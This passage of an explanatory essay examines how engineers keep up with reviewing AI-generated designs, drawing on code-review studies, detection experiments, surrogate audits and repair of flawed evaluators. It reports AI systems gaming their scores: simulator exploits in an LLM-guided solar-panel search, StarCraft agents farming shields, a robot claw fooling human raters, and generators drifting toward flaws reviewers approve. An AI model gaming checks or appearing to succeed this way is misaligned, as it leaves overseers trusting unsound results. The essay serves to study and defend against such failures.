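Coverage is easy to count if the software records who opened each design. Depth is how thoroughly an engineer inspects a design. An engineer who reads a bracket's stress plot and spends 20 minutes thinking about missing loads inspects it more deeply than one who glances at its shape. Review times and written comments give a rough idea of depth. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because a company rarely knows how many flaws its reviewers missed.

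The number of flaws that get past review is

flaws that escape = designs issued × flaws per design × (1 − coverage × detection rate).

The share of all flaws that reviewers find is coverage times the detection rate, so the share they miss is 1 minus that product. Depth isn't in the formula because it affects the missed share only by changing the detection rate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's designs average one flaw in every 20 designs. The company goes from issuing 100 designs a year to issuing 300, while coverage falls from 90 to 70 per cent and the detection rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent.

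| Designs issued | Coverage | Detection rate | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 60% | 2.3 |
| 300 | 90% | 60% | 6.9 |
| 300 | 70% | 60% | 8.7 |
| 300 | 90% | 40% | 9.6 |
| 300 | 70% | 40% | 10.8 |

Issuing more designs would triple the number of escaped flaws even if the engineers reviewed as well as before, and this accounts for more than half of the increase from 2.3 to 10.8. The share of flaws that escape is a better measure of review quality, and it rises from 46 to 72 per cent.

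The formula assumes that flaws are equally common in the designs that engineers inspect and those they skip. If the engineers skip only small variations on a proven bracket, fewer flaws will escape than the formula predicts. The result is also an average, and the actual number can be far higher or lower. If 300 brackets all lack a rib because nobody entered the hose's pull as a load, one alert engineer may catch the flaw in all of them, or all 300 may go into service.

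*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives some idea of how error detection can depend on how much a reviewer checks. It tested one AI model as a reviewer of AI-written drafts containing planted errors. The model caught none of the errors when it could look nothing up, 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped most, partly because the model was twice as likely as chance to pick the faulty line to check. Cutting the lookups from nine to three reduced the checking by two thirds, but the model then missed about half of the errors.

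When the model could decide how much to check, it nearly always checked everything or nothing. It switched between the two at about the error rate where checking became worthwhile, given the costs in its instructions. If engineers behaved similarly, a team that averaged 10 minutes per bracket might be spending 20 minutes on half the brackets and none on the rest. But the experiment had only 25 drafts for each number of lookups and didn't directly measure how people behave.

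There doesn't seem to be a published study that measures how engineers' detection rate changes as they receive more generated designs for parts. The drone experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest. Students picked the best drone less often from larger sets, but missing the best of 16 drones is different from missing an unsafe one. The best field evidence comes from software, where companies routinely record each change and review.

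### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. After ten months, the developers were close to the target.

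| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of people reviewing | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total amount of human review increased, even though the share of changes reviewed fell. For every 100 changes before the rise in volume, there were 310 afterwards. Roughly 211 of those had a human review, up from 89, and 65 had a written comment, up from 39. The number with no human review also rose, from 11 to about 99.

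Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to add. But reviewers who were still finding problems at the old rate would normally have had more to comment on as their workload grew, unless the code had improved or the AI reviewers had already raised the same points.

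If the number of flaws per change stayed constant and human reviewers caught 60 per cent of the flaws in the changes they reviewed, nearly four times as many flaws would have got past them. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of changes. The fall in coverage alone would have raised missed flaws by about 27 per cent. Automated reviewers may have caught some of the flaws that humans missed, but the study doesn't measure how many.

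He and colleagues looked for signs that more bad code was getting through, such as more reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) or more bug fixes soon after a merge. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. After merging a change labelled as AI-written, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy with bug fixes.

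The share of proposed changes that developers merged also stayed fairly steady, falling only from 91 to 85 per cent. The share is a weak measure of quality, because worse code would lower it and more lenient reviewers would raise it.

He and colleagues therefore see no sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out less visible harm. Reverts reflect only faults that someone has noticed and responded to by undoing the change, so they leave out many defects and service failures, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Staff may also have applied the AI label mainly to safer changes, because the company controlled how they used it.

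By April 2026, each developer was making an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. If many repaired new faults, quality fell more than the revert figures suggest.

Human review did not get faster either. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. By then, changes as a whole were moving faster again because more of them were bypassing the human review queue.

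This was one company, with generous AI budgets and many new projects. Its experience shows that coverage and written comments can fall substantially within a year or so without an obvious jump in reverts. A company that watched only its revert rate would have had little warning that people were reading less of the code.

### Public code repositories

Similar changes appear in some open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. It compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

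Human review coverage mostly held steady. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no detectable AI use, the same as in 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. Coverage was much lower for 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 changes in a quarter. It fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent, or to around 40 per cent when counting only repositories that were active throughout.

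Written comments became much sparser, even where coverage was steady. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their 2024 level for changes that used AI and 46 per cent for the others. Over the same period, the number of lines submitted by the typical regular contributor nearly tripled. Multiplying these figures suggests that comments per contributor stayed about level or rose slightly, so reviewers may have been spreading a similar number of comments over far more code.

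That calculation is rough because the figures come from somewhat different groups of changes. AI tools may also write longer code for the same task, so a reviewer could make every useful comment and still leave fewer per line. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention. They use it to argue for audits in which developers must explain their work, but they didn't test whether more flaws got through.

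*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of AI-written code became more common. The share of coding agents' merged changes that had no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, the same as for changes written by people. Developers may have trusted the agents too much at first and then become more careful.

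However, this result depends on whether the developer who asked an agent for a change counts as its reviewer or its author. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes received more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counted as a reviewer, but less if the developer counted as the author. That developer was the only person who examined 40.1 per cent of the agents' changes. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5 per cent.

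A company measuring review coverage of its brackets would also have to decide whether to count the engineer who set up the generative study as a reviewer. That engineer has certainly looked at the result, but is the person least likely to notice a load they forgot to enter. Counting them could bring coverage to 100 per cent without anyone else seeing the brackets.

### The same reviewers over seven months

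Figures for a whole company or repository can change because the reviewers change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, over up to seven months.

The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest didn't change. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect growing backlogs.

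Approval of human-written changes fell in the same repositories over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people look less carefully after many uneventful reviews. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose also wrote fewer comments.

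But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers would have fewer faults to comment on and more reason to approve. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience, but it used the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation.

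### What reviewers say about their own work

Reviewers can report pressures that the logs don't record. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 others at a large multinational software company. Some questions were about how often a problem occurred and whether it had become more common since people began writing code with AI.

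| Experience when reviewing | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

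One interviewee said that colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review". More than half of those who answered found it harder than before to keep up with the volume, while 22 per cent found it easier.

More encouragingly, 71 per cent said they now focused more on high-level matters such as a change's design and purpose, and 78 per cent of those asked said AI tools had improved the quality of their reviews. If software checks a bracket for thin walls and misplaced holes, an engineer may similarly have more time to think about the hose. But interviewees said the shift in focus was partly forced on them, because they no longer had time to read everything.

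People who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the longest queues had the most reason to try it.

The survey measures opinions, not missed flaws, and only about 9 per cent of the people invited gave usable answers. Struggling reviewers may have been especially keen to respond, or too busy to. Even so, many reviewers evidently believe their inspections have become shallower, which fits the fall in written comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

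### Faster inspection

Software teams were limiting the speed of reviews long before AI wrote much code. An article on the trade site CM Crossroads reports that reviewers became less effective at finding defects the more code they had to review. It recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time, and at most 400, at under 500 lines an hour. In a code-review study quoted by the blogger Conley, when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87 per cent of cases.

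These figures don't prove that speed caused the misses. A reviewer may go quickly because the code is simple, and simple code may have fewer defects to find. Statistical models can reduce this problem by accounting for other differences. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used this approach to study review rates in two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The data came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work.

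Even careful reviewers miss many flaws. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports that people taking courses in personal review found 53 per cent of their design defects during the design review. The 60 per cent detection rate in the bracket example is therefore not especially pessimistic, although a person checking their own program may miss different things from an engineer checking a generated shape.

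The patent data described earlier are stronger evidence about the effect of time itself, but they show which applications examiners approved, not how many known flaws the examiners found.

### When flaws are rare

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent. Later experiments found the same effect in other tasks, such as looking for road hazards and searching medical images.

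*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and US airport security staff were also susceptible to the low-prevalence effect. The targets they look for can be much rarer than those in most experiments. In North American breast screening, about three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

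Part of the explanation may be habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who nearly always answer "absent" can get used to that response and give it before they have finished looking. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

The bracket formula has separate terms for flaws per design and the detection rate, but these experiments suggest that the two are linked. Suppose a better filter reduces the number of flawed brackets among 1,000 from 500 to 10, and the engineers inspect all 1,000 and miss flaws at the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured. The number of flawed brackets they miss falls from 35 to 3. The filter is well worth having, but it reduces the number missed only about 12-fold, compared with a 50-fold reduction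 in flawed brackets.

The effect is hard to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports tests of seven ways to reduce it, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. People found more of the rare targets only when the task included short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. These bursts also led to more false alarms.

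These results apply best to flaws that an engineer can see and would recognise, such as a thin arm, because the people in the experiments knew what they were looking for. A missing load doesn't appear in the picture. To notice it, an engineer has to remember something about how people use the pump, and search experiments don't show how often that happens.

### How physical parts differ from software

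The company in He and colleagues' study may have managed with less human review partly because software is easier to test than a physical part. Developers can run thousands of automatic tests on a change within minutes, and those tests run the actual program. The equivalent tests for a bracket mostly run on a model of it and can share the evaluator's errors, so a bracket may need human review more than a software change that has passed its tests.

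Feedback is also slower for parts than for software. A faulty software change may cause trouble the day it goes live, while a bracket may crack only after months of vibration. If a company issues 300 bracket designs a year and a certain kind of crack takes 18 months to appear, its engineers will have approved 450 designs before they see the first crack.

Mistakes in physical parts are also more expensive to undo than mistakes in software. A developer can often reverse a change with another change, although any data it has damaged may be harder to restore. To replace a bracket, the company has to make a new part, find every machine that has the old one and send someone to swap it. A missed flaw therefore causes a larger loss, which justifies more inspection of each design.

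Some physical products, however, must pass tests on real parts before sale or use, while software changes often go live without any comparable outside requirement. If physical tests catch a share *t* of the flaws that reviewers miss, the number of flaws that reach service is the escape formula's result times (1 − *t*).

In the invented example, 10.8 flaws get past review. Tests that catch half of them would leave 5.4, which is still more than twice the 2.3 that got past review when the company issued only 100 designs. The tests would have to catch 79 per cent to bring the number back to 2.3. They are most likely to do so if they load the part in ways that the evaluator and the reviewers didn't consider.

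Test rigs have limited hours as well. As the number of designs grows, a company that can't expand its laboratory may test only some of them or shorten each test. An endurance test that stops after a week won't find a crack that takes two weeks to form.

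## Sampling designs and correcting the evaluator

A company that can test only some of its bracket designs can still learn something about the rest, depending on how it picks them. The simplest way is to pick at random. If a flaw affects a share *p* of a large set, the chance that *n* randomly chosen designs are all free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one flawed design, engineers need to inspect

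*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

designs, rounded up. This is roughly 3/*p*.

| Share of designs with the flaw | Designs to inspect | Hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 |

The size of a large set hardly matters, so 299 inspections are as informative about a million designs as about 100,000. Smaller sets need somewhat fewer. If 10 of 1,000 brackets have the flaw, 258 inspections are enough, but if only one has it, the engineers must inspect 950.

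The formula also assumes that engineers recognise the flaw every time they see it. If they notice it only 60 per cent of the time, *p* becomes 0.6*p*, and the 299 inspections become 498. This adjustment treats each inspection as an independent chance to notice the flaw, which is wrong for the missing pull on the hose. An engineer who doesn't think of the hose when looking at the first bracket probably won't think of it at the ninth, so showing one bracket to a technician would be better.

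Finding no flaws in a random sample sets an upper limit on how common flaws are. If two engineers inspect 90 random brackets in a week and find nothing, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3.3 per cent have a flaw they would recognise, so a set of 1,000 could still contain about 30 such brackets.

### Sampling by rank, novelty and consequence

Those 30 brackets may include the one the company is about to make. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 brackets are evaluator exploits and all 10 rank in the top 20. A random sample of 40 from all 1,000 brackets has a 34 per cent chance of including at least one exploit, while a random sample of four from the top 20 has a 96 per cent chance.

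Ma and Zhao (2026) show in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* how large this gap can get. If a surrogate badly overrates a share *p* of all candidates, the chance that the top-ranked of *N* candidates is badly overrated can be almost *Np*, capped at 100 per cent. To guarantee from a random sample that this chance is at most 1 per cent for the top-ranked of 100 brackets, engineers must show that *p* is at most 0.01 per cent. By the formula above, that takes nearly 30,000 checks.

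The engineers could instead draw 100 candidates, check only the one the surrogate ranks highest, and repeat. About 300 checks then give the same guarantee, because the engineers are directly sampling the top-ranked candidates.

Rank isn't the only reason to inspect some designs more often than others. With 40 inspections to spend, which take just over 13 hours, a team might divide them like this:

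| Group | Inspections | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 by score | 10 | Scoring errors collect there |
| Shapes least like the surrogate's training data or the company's earlier parts | 10 | The evaluator is least reliable there |
| Designs whose failure would do the most harm | 10 | Each flaw found saves more |
| Random picks from the rest | 10 | Flaws may be where nobody expects them |

The consequences of failure hardly differ between candidates for one pump bracket, because they would all hold the same pump, but they differ a lot between products. If a bracket hangs above a walkway and finding a fault in it saves 1,000 hours instead of 100, the two-hour inspection in the earlier example becomes worthwhile at a fault probability of 0.25 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent.

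When engineers inspect a larger share of some groups than others, the sample average is misleading unless they weight each group by its size. Suppose they inspect 10 of the top 20 brackets and find five exploits, then inspect 30 of the other 980 and find none. Exploits make up 12.5 per cent of the sample, but the weighted estimate for all 1,000 brackets is (20 × 0.5 + 980 × 0)/1,000, or 1 per cent.

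### Planting faults to measure detection

Sampling finds flaws but doesn't show how many the reviewers missed. A company can estimate that by planting known faults in the normal queue. If it plants 20 faulty brackets and the reviewers find 12, their estimated detection rate is 60 per cent.

That estimate is rough, because with 20 planted faults the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. With 200 faults and 120 found, the interval would narrow to between 53 and 67 per cent, but reviewers would spend 67 hours on brackets that nobody intends to make.

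The company can use the rate to estimate how many real flaws remain. If the reviewers also found six real flaws in the same batch, a 60 per cent detection rate implies that the batch had about 10 and they missed about four. The ends of the interval give a range of one to 11 missed flaws. The measured rate can also replace the guess in the formula for escaped flaws.

Airport security is the established example. On many X-ray machines, software called threat image projection occasionally inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was a test. Supervisors get a detection rate from ordinary shifts, when screeners are as tired and bored as usual. Screeners also see more threats than they otherwise would, which may help them, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

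The method measures only how well people find the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. In the experiment on emissions figures described earlier, people caught 82 per cent of spelling errors and 31 per cent of errors that required knowing the accounting rules. Their expected detection rate would be about 57 per cent on a test with 10 errors of each kind, but about 77 per cent on a test with 18 spelling errors and two rule errors.

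Anyone can add a thin arm or a misplaced hole to a finished bracket model in a few minutes. A realistic missing load takes more work, because someone has to remove the load from a sound study, rerun the generator so that the shape adapts to the omission, and leave a load list that looks complete. Past failures are a good source of such faults, but they don't include kinds of failure the company hasn't yet experienced.

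If a reviewer approves a planted bracket, the release system must reliably stop it before it reaches the workshop.

### Repairing the score

When a reviewer finds a flaw that came from the evaluator, rejecting the design removes only that instance of it. Suppose a wrong fatigue value in the evaluator would affect 50 future designs, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of them. They would reject 30 designs, and 20 would still go into use. Correcting the value might take two days, but it would prevent the flaw in all 50 designs.

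The correction also changes which designs score well in the optimization, just as adding the sideways load makes it worthwhile to keep the pump bracket's diagonal rib.

A repair can expose another fault, however. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) describe such a case in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. They wanted an arrangement of solar panels on a flat roof that would collect more energy over a day than panels lying flat. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generated the geometry, and a simulator scored each design by tracing sunlight to the panels at six-minute intervals.

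The early winning designs collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The score didn't require panels to be attached to anything, and light could pass beneath a floating one. A coding agent, working with a human expert, identified the problem and wrote a new test. The test starts from the panels that touch the ground, moves from panel to panel through shared corners, and counts how many it reaches. A design gets a heavy penalty if the test misses any panel.

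The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator checked for shadows at discrete points and missed obstructions between surfaces that were almost touching, so several panels could collect the same light. The team penalised overlap. They also enforced the boundaries of the permitted space, because some designs had avoided shadows by moving outside it.

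After these repairs, the best design with five times the area of a flat panel collected 2.3 times as much energy as the panel. It beat an earlier human design of the same area, an open cube, by 2.9 per cent. The early runs may have had different area limits, so the repairs may not explain all of the drop from 4 times to 2.3 times. But the valid improvement over the human design was far smaller than the first scores suggested.

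Brenner and colleagues say they eliminated the exploits, but their evidence is only that they found no more. All the results are simulated, and the 2.9 per cent advantage is small enough that a minor remaining error could matter. The score also covers only 21 June in Boston. One of the later designs tilts many of its panels 19 degrees to the south, which matches the sun's angle from vertical at noon on that date. In December the noon sun there is about 66 degrees from vertical. The team chose a single day for illustration, but anyone who built the design for year-round use would, like the engineer who forgot the hose, be relying on a score that left out a requirement.

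New exploits can also follow a repair in fields other than solar panels. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of unexpected results from machine learning. In one, researchers rewarded programs playing the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units. Some enemies have shields that recover, so the programs let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the fight. After the researchers fixed that, the programs found a way to break the simulator. The anecdotes were chosen for being surprising, so they don't show how often a repair leads to another exploit.

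It therefore makes sense to keep one check out of the repair process. *OPERA* (2026), a paper on automated optical experiments, counts how often the score rises without any physical improvement, judged against a reference hidden from the system. A bracket team could do the same with a few physical tests whose results never go into the evaluator. If scores keep rising after a repair but the test results don't improve, the search has probably found another error in the evaluator.

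Repairs should also leave the sound parts of the evaluator alone. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method in which people compare the behaviour a flawed score produces with behaviour from a trusted reference, and the score is then changed only where it was wrongly high. On standard tests of sequential decisions, this worked substantially better than learning a new score from people's preferences alone. For brackets, the trusted reference could be the company's standard part. An engineer who prefers it to the highest-scoring generated bracket has to say why, and the reason may be a load missing from the evaluator.

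### What an audit of a surrogate can guarantee

Ma and Zhao's August 2026 paper sets out when engineers may rely on a surrogate and what it takes to find out. Their main rule is that engineers may use the surrogate's predictions to choose which candidates to try next, but may count only true evaluations as evidence for a conclusion. Under this rule, a bad surrogate can waste evaluations, but it can't make the statistical guarantee false. Ma and Zhao show that if predictions count as measurements, a search can certify the wrong candidate with certainty without running any true evaluations.

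Good average accuracy does not guarantee that the top-ranked candidate is good. In one construction, half the candidates have a true value of 1 and half a value of 0. The surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it gives one worthless candidate a score slightly above 1, which ranks that candidate first. With 1,000 candidates and a score of 1.1 for that one, *R*², a common measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, is 0.995.

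They also tested surrogates on three problems for which they knew the true value of every option. Each problem involved choosing settings or structures for machine-learning models, with between 576 and 15,625 options. Two surrogates of the same type, trained in the same way, overrated 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of randomly sampled options. But when each was used to select its highest-rated option from 1,000, one never selected a badly overrated option and the other always did. Auditing their top picks could therefore reveal a difference that a random audit would miss.

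The price of such an audit depends on what the company wants it to guarantee.

| Guarantee about the top pick from 100 candidates | True evaluations needed | Time for brackets at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Its value falls below a stated floor at most 20% of the time | 120 | 20 hours |
| It is close to the best of the 100 at least 90% of the time | At least 5,990 | About six weeks |

In the tests, all 12 surrogates that passed the audit with fewer evaluations met their guarantee, and their top picks fell below the floor 3 to 10 per cent of the time. The second guarantee needs so many evaluations because it requires showing that a rare event happens less than about 0.1 per cent of the time. That takes 2,995 rounds of two evaluations each, as in the table of sample sizes.

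A guarantee applies to one trained model and one source of candidates. If the company retrains the surrogate or changes the generator, it has to repeat the audit. When Ma and Zhao changed the task, new audits that took as much effort as the originals restored the guarantee in all 24 cases.

In a search for many designs in the top 1 per cent, an audited surrogate cut the number of true evaluations per design by a factor of 25 compared with picking candidates at random, which is a weak baseline. After counting the evaluations used for the audit and the training data, the factor was 14 for 100 designs and 6 for 25 designs. The approach broke even at about four designs, so a company that needs only one pump bracket would use fewer evaluations by picking at random.

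In the paper's simulated problems with deliberately overrated candidates, correcting the highest-scoring predictions first restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 corrections. Correcting predictions at random hadn't restored it in any case after 6,400. Checking the highest-scoring brackets and feeding the results back into the surrogate is therefore probably a good use of the solver's time.

Searching with a surrogate doesn't always produce errors this large. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) trained generators through a surrogate to design laser pulses for fusion experiments. The surrogate estimated that the two best generators missed their targets by 1.9 and 1.7 per cent, and in the full simulator both errors were about 2 per cent. But their targets were outcomes that existing pulses had already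 achieved, while an optimizer looking for the lightest possible bracket has more opportunity to move outside the training data.

For the bracket, the "true" evaluation would be a finite element run, so a surrogate can pass the audit even if that run omits the pull on the hose.

### Whether flaws stay local, visible and correctable

Engineers using narrow design tools can tolerate some missed flaws if each one affects a single product, appears early and is easy to fix. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives reasons to expect missed flaws to meet these conditions even with very capable design software. A design task uses limited materials and time for ends that are "bounded in space, time, and value". The software has specialised components, so faults are easier to isolate. People monitor the products in use, and developers use that experience to upgrade the components. Drexler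 also treats human oversight as part of working out what the client wants, so engineers have less reason to see it as a delay to be minimised.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for building controllable tools instead of AI that is all of highly capable, general and autonomous. Its chapter on tools, *Engineering the future*, calls for numerical guarantees where a tool acts on its own, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical fields. Finding no flaws in 299 randomly chosen brackets would be a modest example, since it supports a flaw rate below 1 per cent.

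Both also accept that tools can do harm. Drexler writes that effective oversight isn't enough to avoid enormous problems, because a system can give people what they think they want and still have bad results. Aguirre admits in the chapter that narrow systems may have exploitable weaknesses, and answers "a clear...maybe" to whether people can manage powerful tools. Neither claims that every flaw will be harmless, so it is useful to ask when their reasons apply.

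They apply well to a prototype pump bracket on a test bench. If it bends, one pump is out of use, the engineer sees the damage the same day, and the workshop makes another.

When a company uses one evaluator for many products, a flaw is less likely to be confined to one of them. Suppose the company issues 300 designs a year. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a flaw, about 15 will be flawed, and more than 30 would be very unlikely. If the flaw instead comes from a material value that all the designs share, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the value is wrong, the expected number of flawed designs is still 15. But there is now a 95 per cent chance that no design is affected and a 5 per cent chance that all 300 are.

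Sharing an evaluator also has an advantage. If the same flaw appears in 300 designs, reviewers have 300 chances to find it, and correcting the evaluator once fixes every later design. Drexler's argument about upgrading components from experience is strongest here, as long as engineers gain that experience before most of the parts are in service.

Flaws that take a long time to develop won't appear until many parts are in use. In the earlier example, the company issues 450 designs before anyone sees the first crack. If it makes 20 copies of each, 9,000 parts are in use by then. Engineers can speed up some kinds of damage in tests, for instance by vibrating a bracket harder than the pump would, but corrosion and wear may not speed up in the same proportion.

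Monitoring also depends on people recognising a failure as a design problem. A technician who finds a bent bracket may fit a spare and go back to work. Unless the company asks for the old part, or notices that it is selling a lot of spares, nobody connects the damage with the load list.

Correcting the evaluator does not fix brackets already installed on machines. The company can rescore the designs it has issued, and 300 finite element runs at 10 minutes each would take only 50 hours. But to replace the parts that fail the new check, it needs records of which evaluator version, loads and material data each design relied on, and where every copy went. These records take little effort to keep from the start but may be impossible to reconstruct later.

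The part's use can also change. A customer might hang a 9 kg pump from a bracket designed for 6 kg, or drill a hole in the bracket for a cable. Even if the original review was sound, it may not cover these changes. A label stating the maximum load would help with the heavier pump.

Whether a narrow tool's mistakes are manageable depends as much on the company as on the tool. The same optimizer can be low-risk in a workshop that makes one bracket and tests it, but much riskier for a manufacturer that keeps poor records and ships thousands of parts whose designs were scored by a shared evaluator.

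### When approvals train the generator

A company can use its engineers' past decisions to train the generator as well as a filter, so that the generator produces more brackets like the ones they approved. Approval then becomes a proxy objective, and the generator can improve its score by producing brackets that are sound or that only look sound.

Dharna and colleagues retell a well-known case from 2017. Researchers trained a robot claw to grasp objects by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The claw learned to move between the camera and the object, and people who saw it from a single viewpoint couldn't tell that it wasn't holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

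An invented example with brackets shows how this could happen. Suppose 30 per cent of a generator's brackets are sound, 10 per cent have a hidden flaw and 60 per cent are obviously flawed. Engineers approve 90 per cent of the sound ones, 80 per cent of those with a hidden flaw and 5 per cent of the obviously flawed ones. After each round, the company retrains the generator so that its next output has the same mix as the approved brackets.

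| Round | Sound | Hidden flaw | Obvious flaw | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 38% |
| After one round | 71% | 21% | 8% | 81% |
| After two rounds | 79% | 21% | 0.5% | 88% |

The generator has improved, with the share of flawed brackets falling from 70 to about 21 per cent. But hidden flaws are twice as common as before, and almost all the remaining flaws are ones that reviewers usually approve. Reviewers also have little reason to look harder, because the approval rate is rising.

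Results are worse if engineers approve flawed brackets more often than sound ones. In the drone experiment described earlier, many students rejected a better design because it looked odd. If engineers approved only 70 per cent of the sound brackets because their shapes were unfamiliar, but still approved 80 per cent of those with hidden flaws, the flawed share would grow every round, and flawed brackets would outnumber sound ones after nine rounds.

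There don't seem to be published measurements of this effect in mechanical design. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares how scoring errors affect language-model systems when the score is used to train the model, select among outputs or change prompts. Where the error occurs determines which behaviour each method favours, so a defence that works for one may not work for another. An engineer choosing from a fixed set of brackets can pick one with a misleadingly high score only if it is already in the set, whereas training can make such brackets more common.

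Wahi concludes that reliable improvement requires evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimized. Once approvals have become the score, the company can get independent evidence by physically testing some of the approved brackets and keeping the results out of the training data.

Drexler suggests optimizing systems that give advice for the results that would follow *if* the client accepted the advice. A system optimized to produce results has an incentive to get its advice accepted, by manipulation if necessary, and Drexler's objective removes that incentive. Similarly, a company could train its generator on how well brackets perform when built and loaded, and leave engineers' approval out of the score. Drexler adds that competition may still favour systems whose output is appealing. For example, a software vendor whose customers judge it by how many candidates they approve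 would have a commercial reason to train on approvals.

Performance data is slower and more expensive to collect than approvals, so many companies will probably use both. They could at least record why an engineer rejected a bracket. From a rejection alone, the generator learns to avoid brackets that look similar, but if the engineer notes that the bracket has nothing to resist a pull on the hose, someone can add that load to the evaluator.
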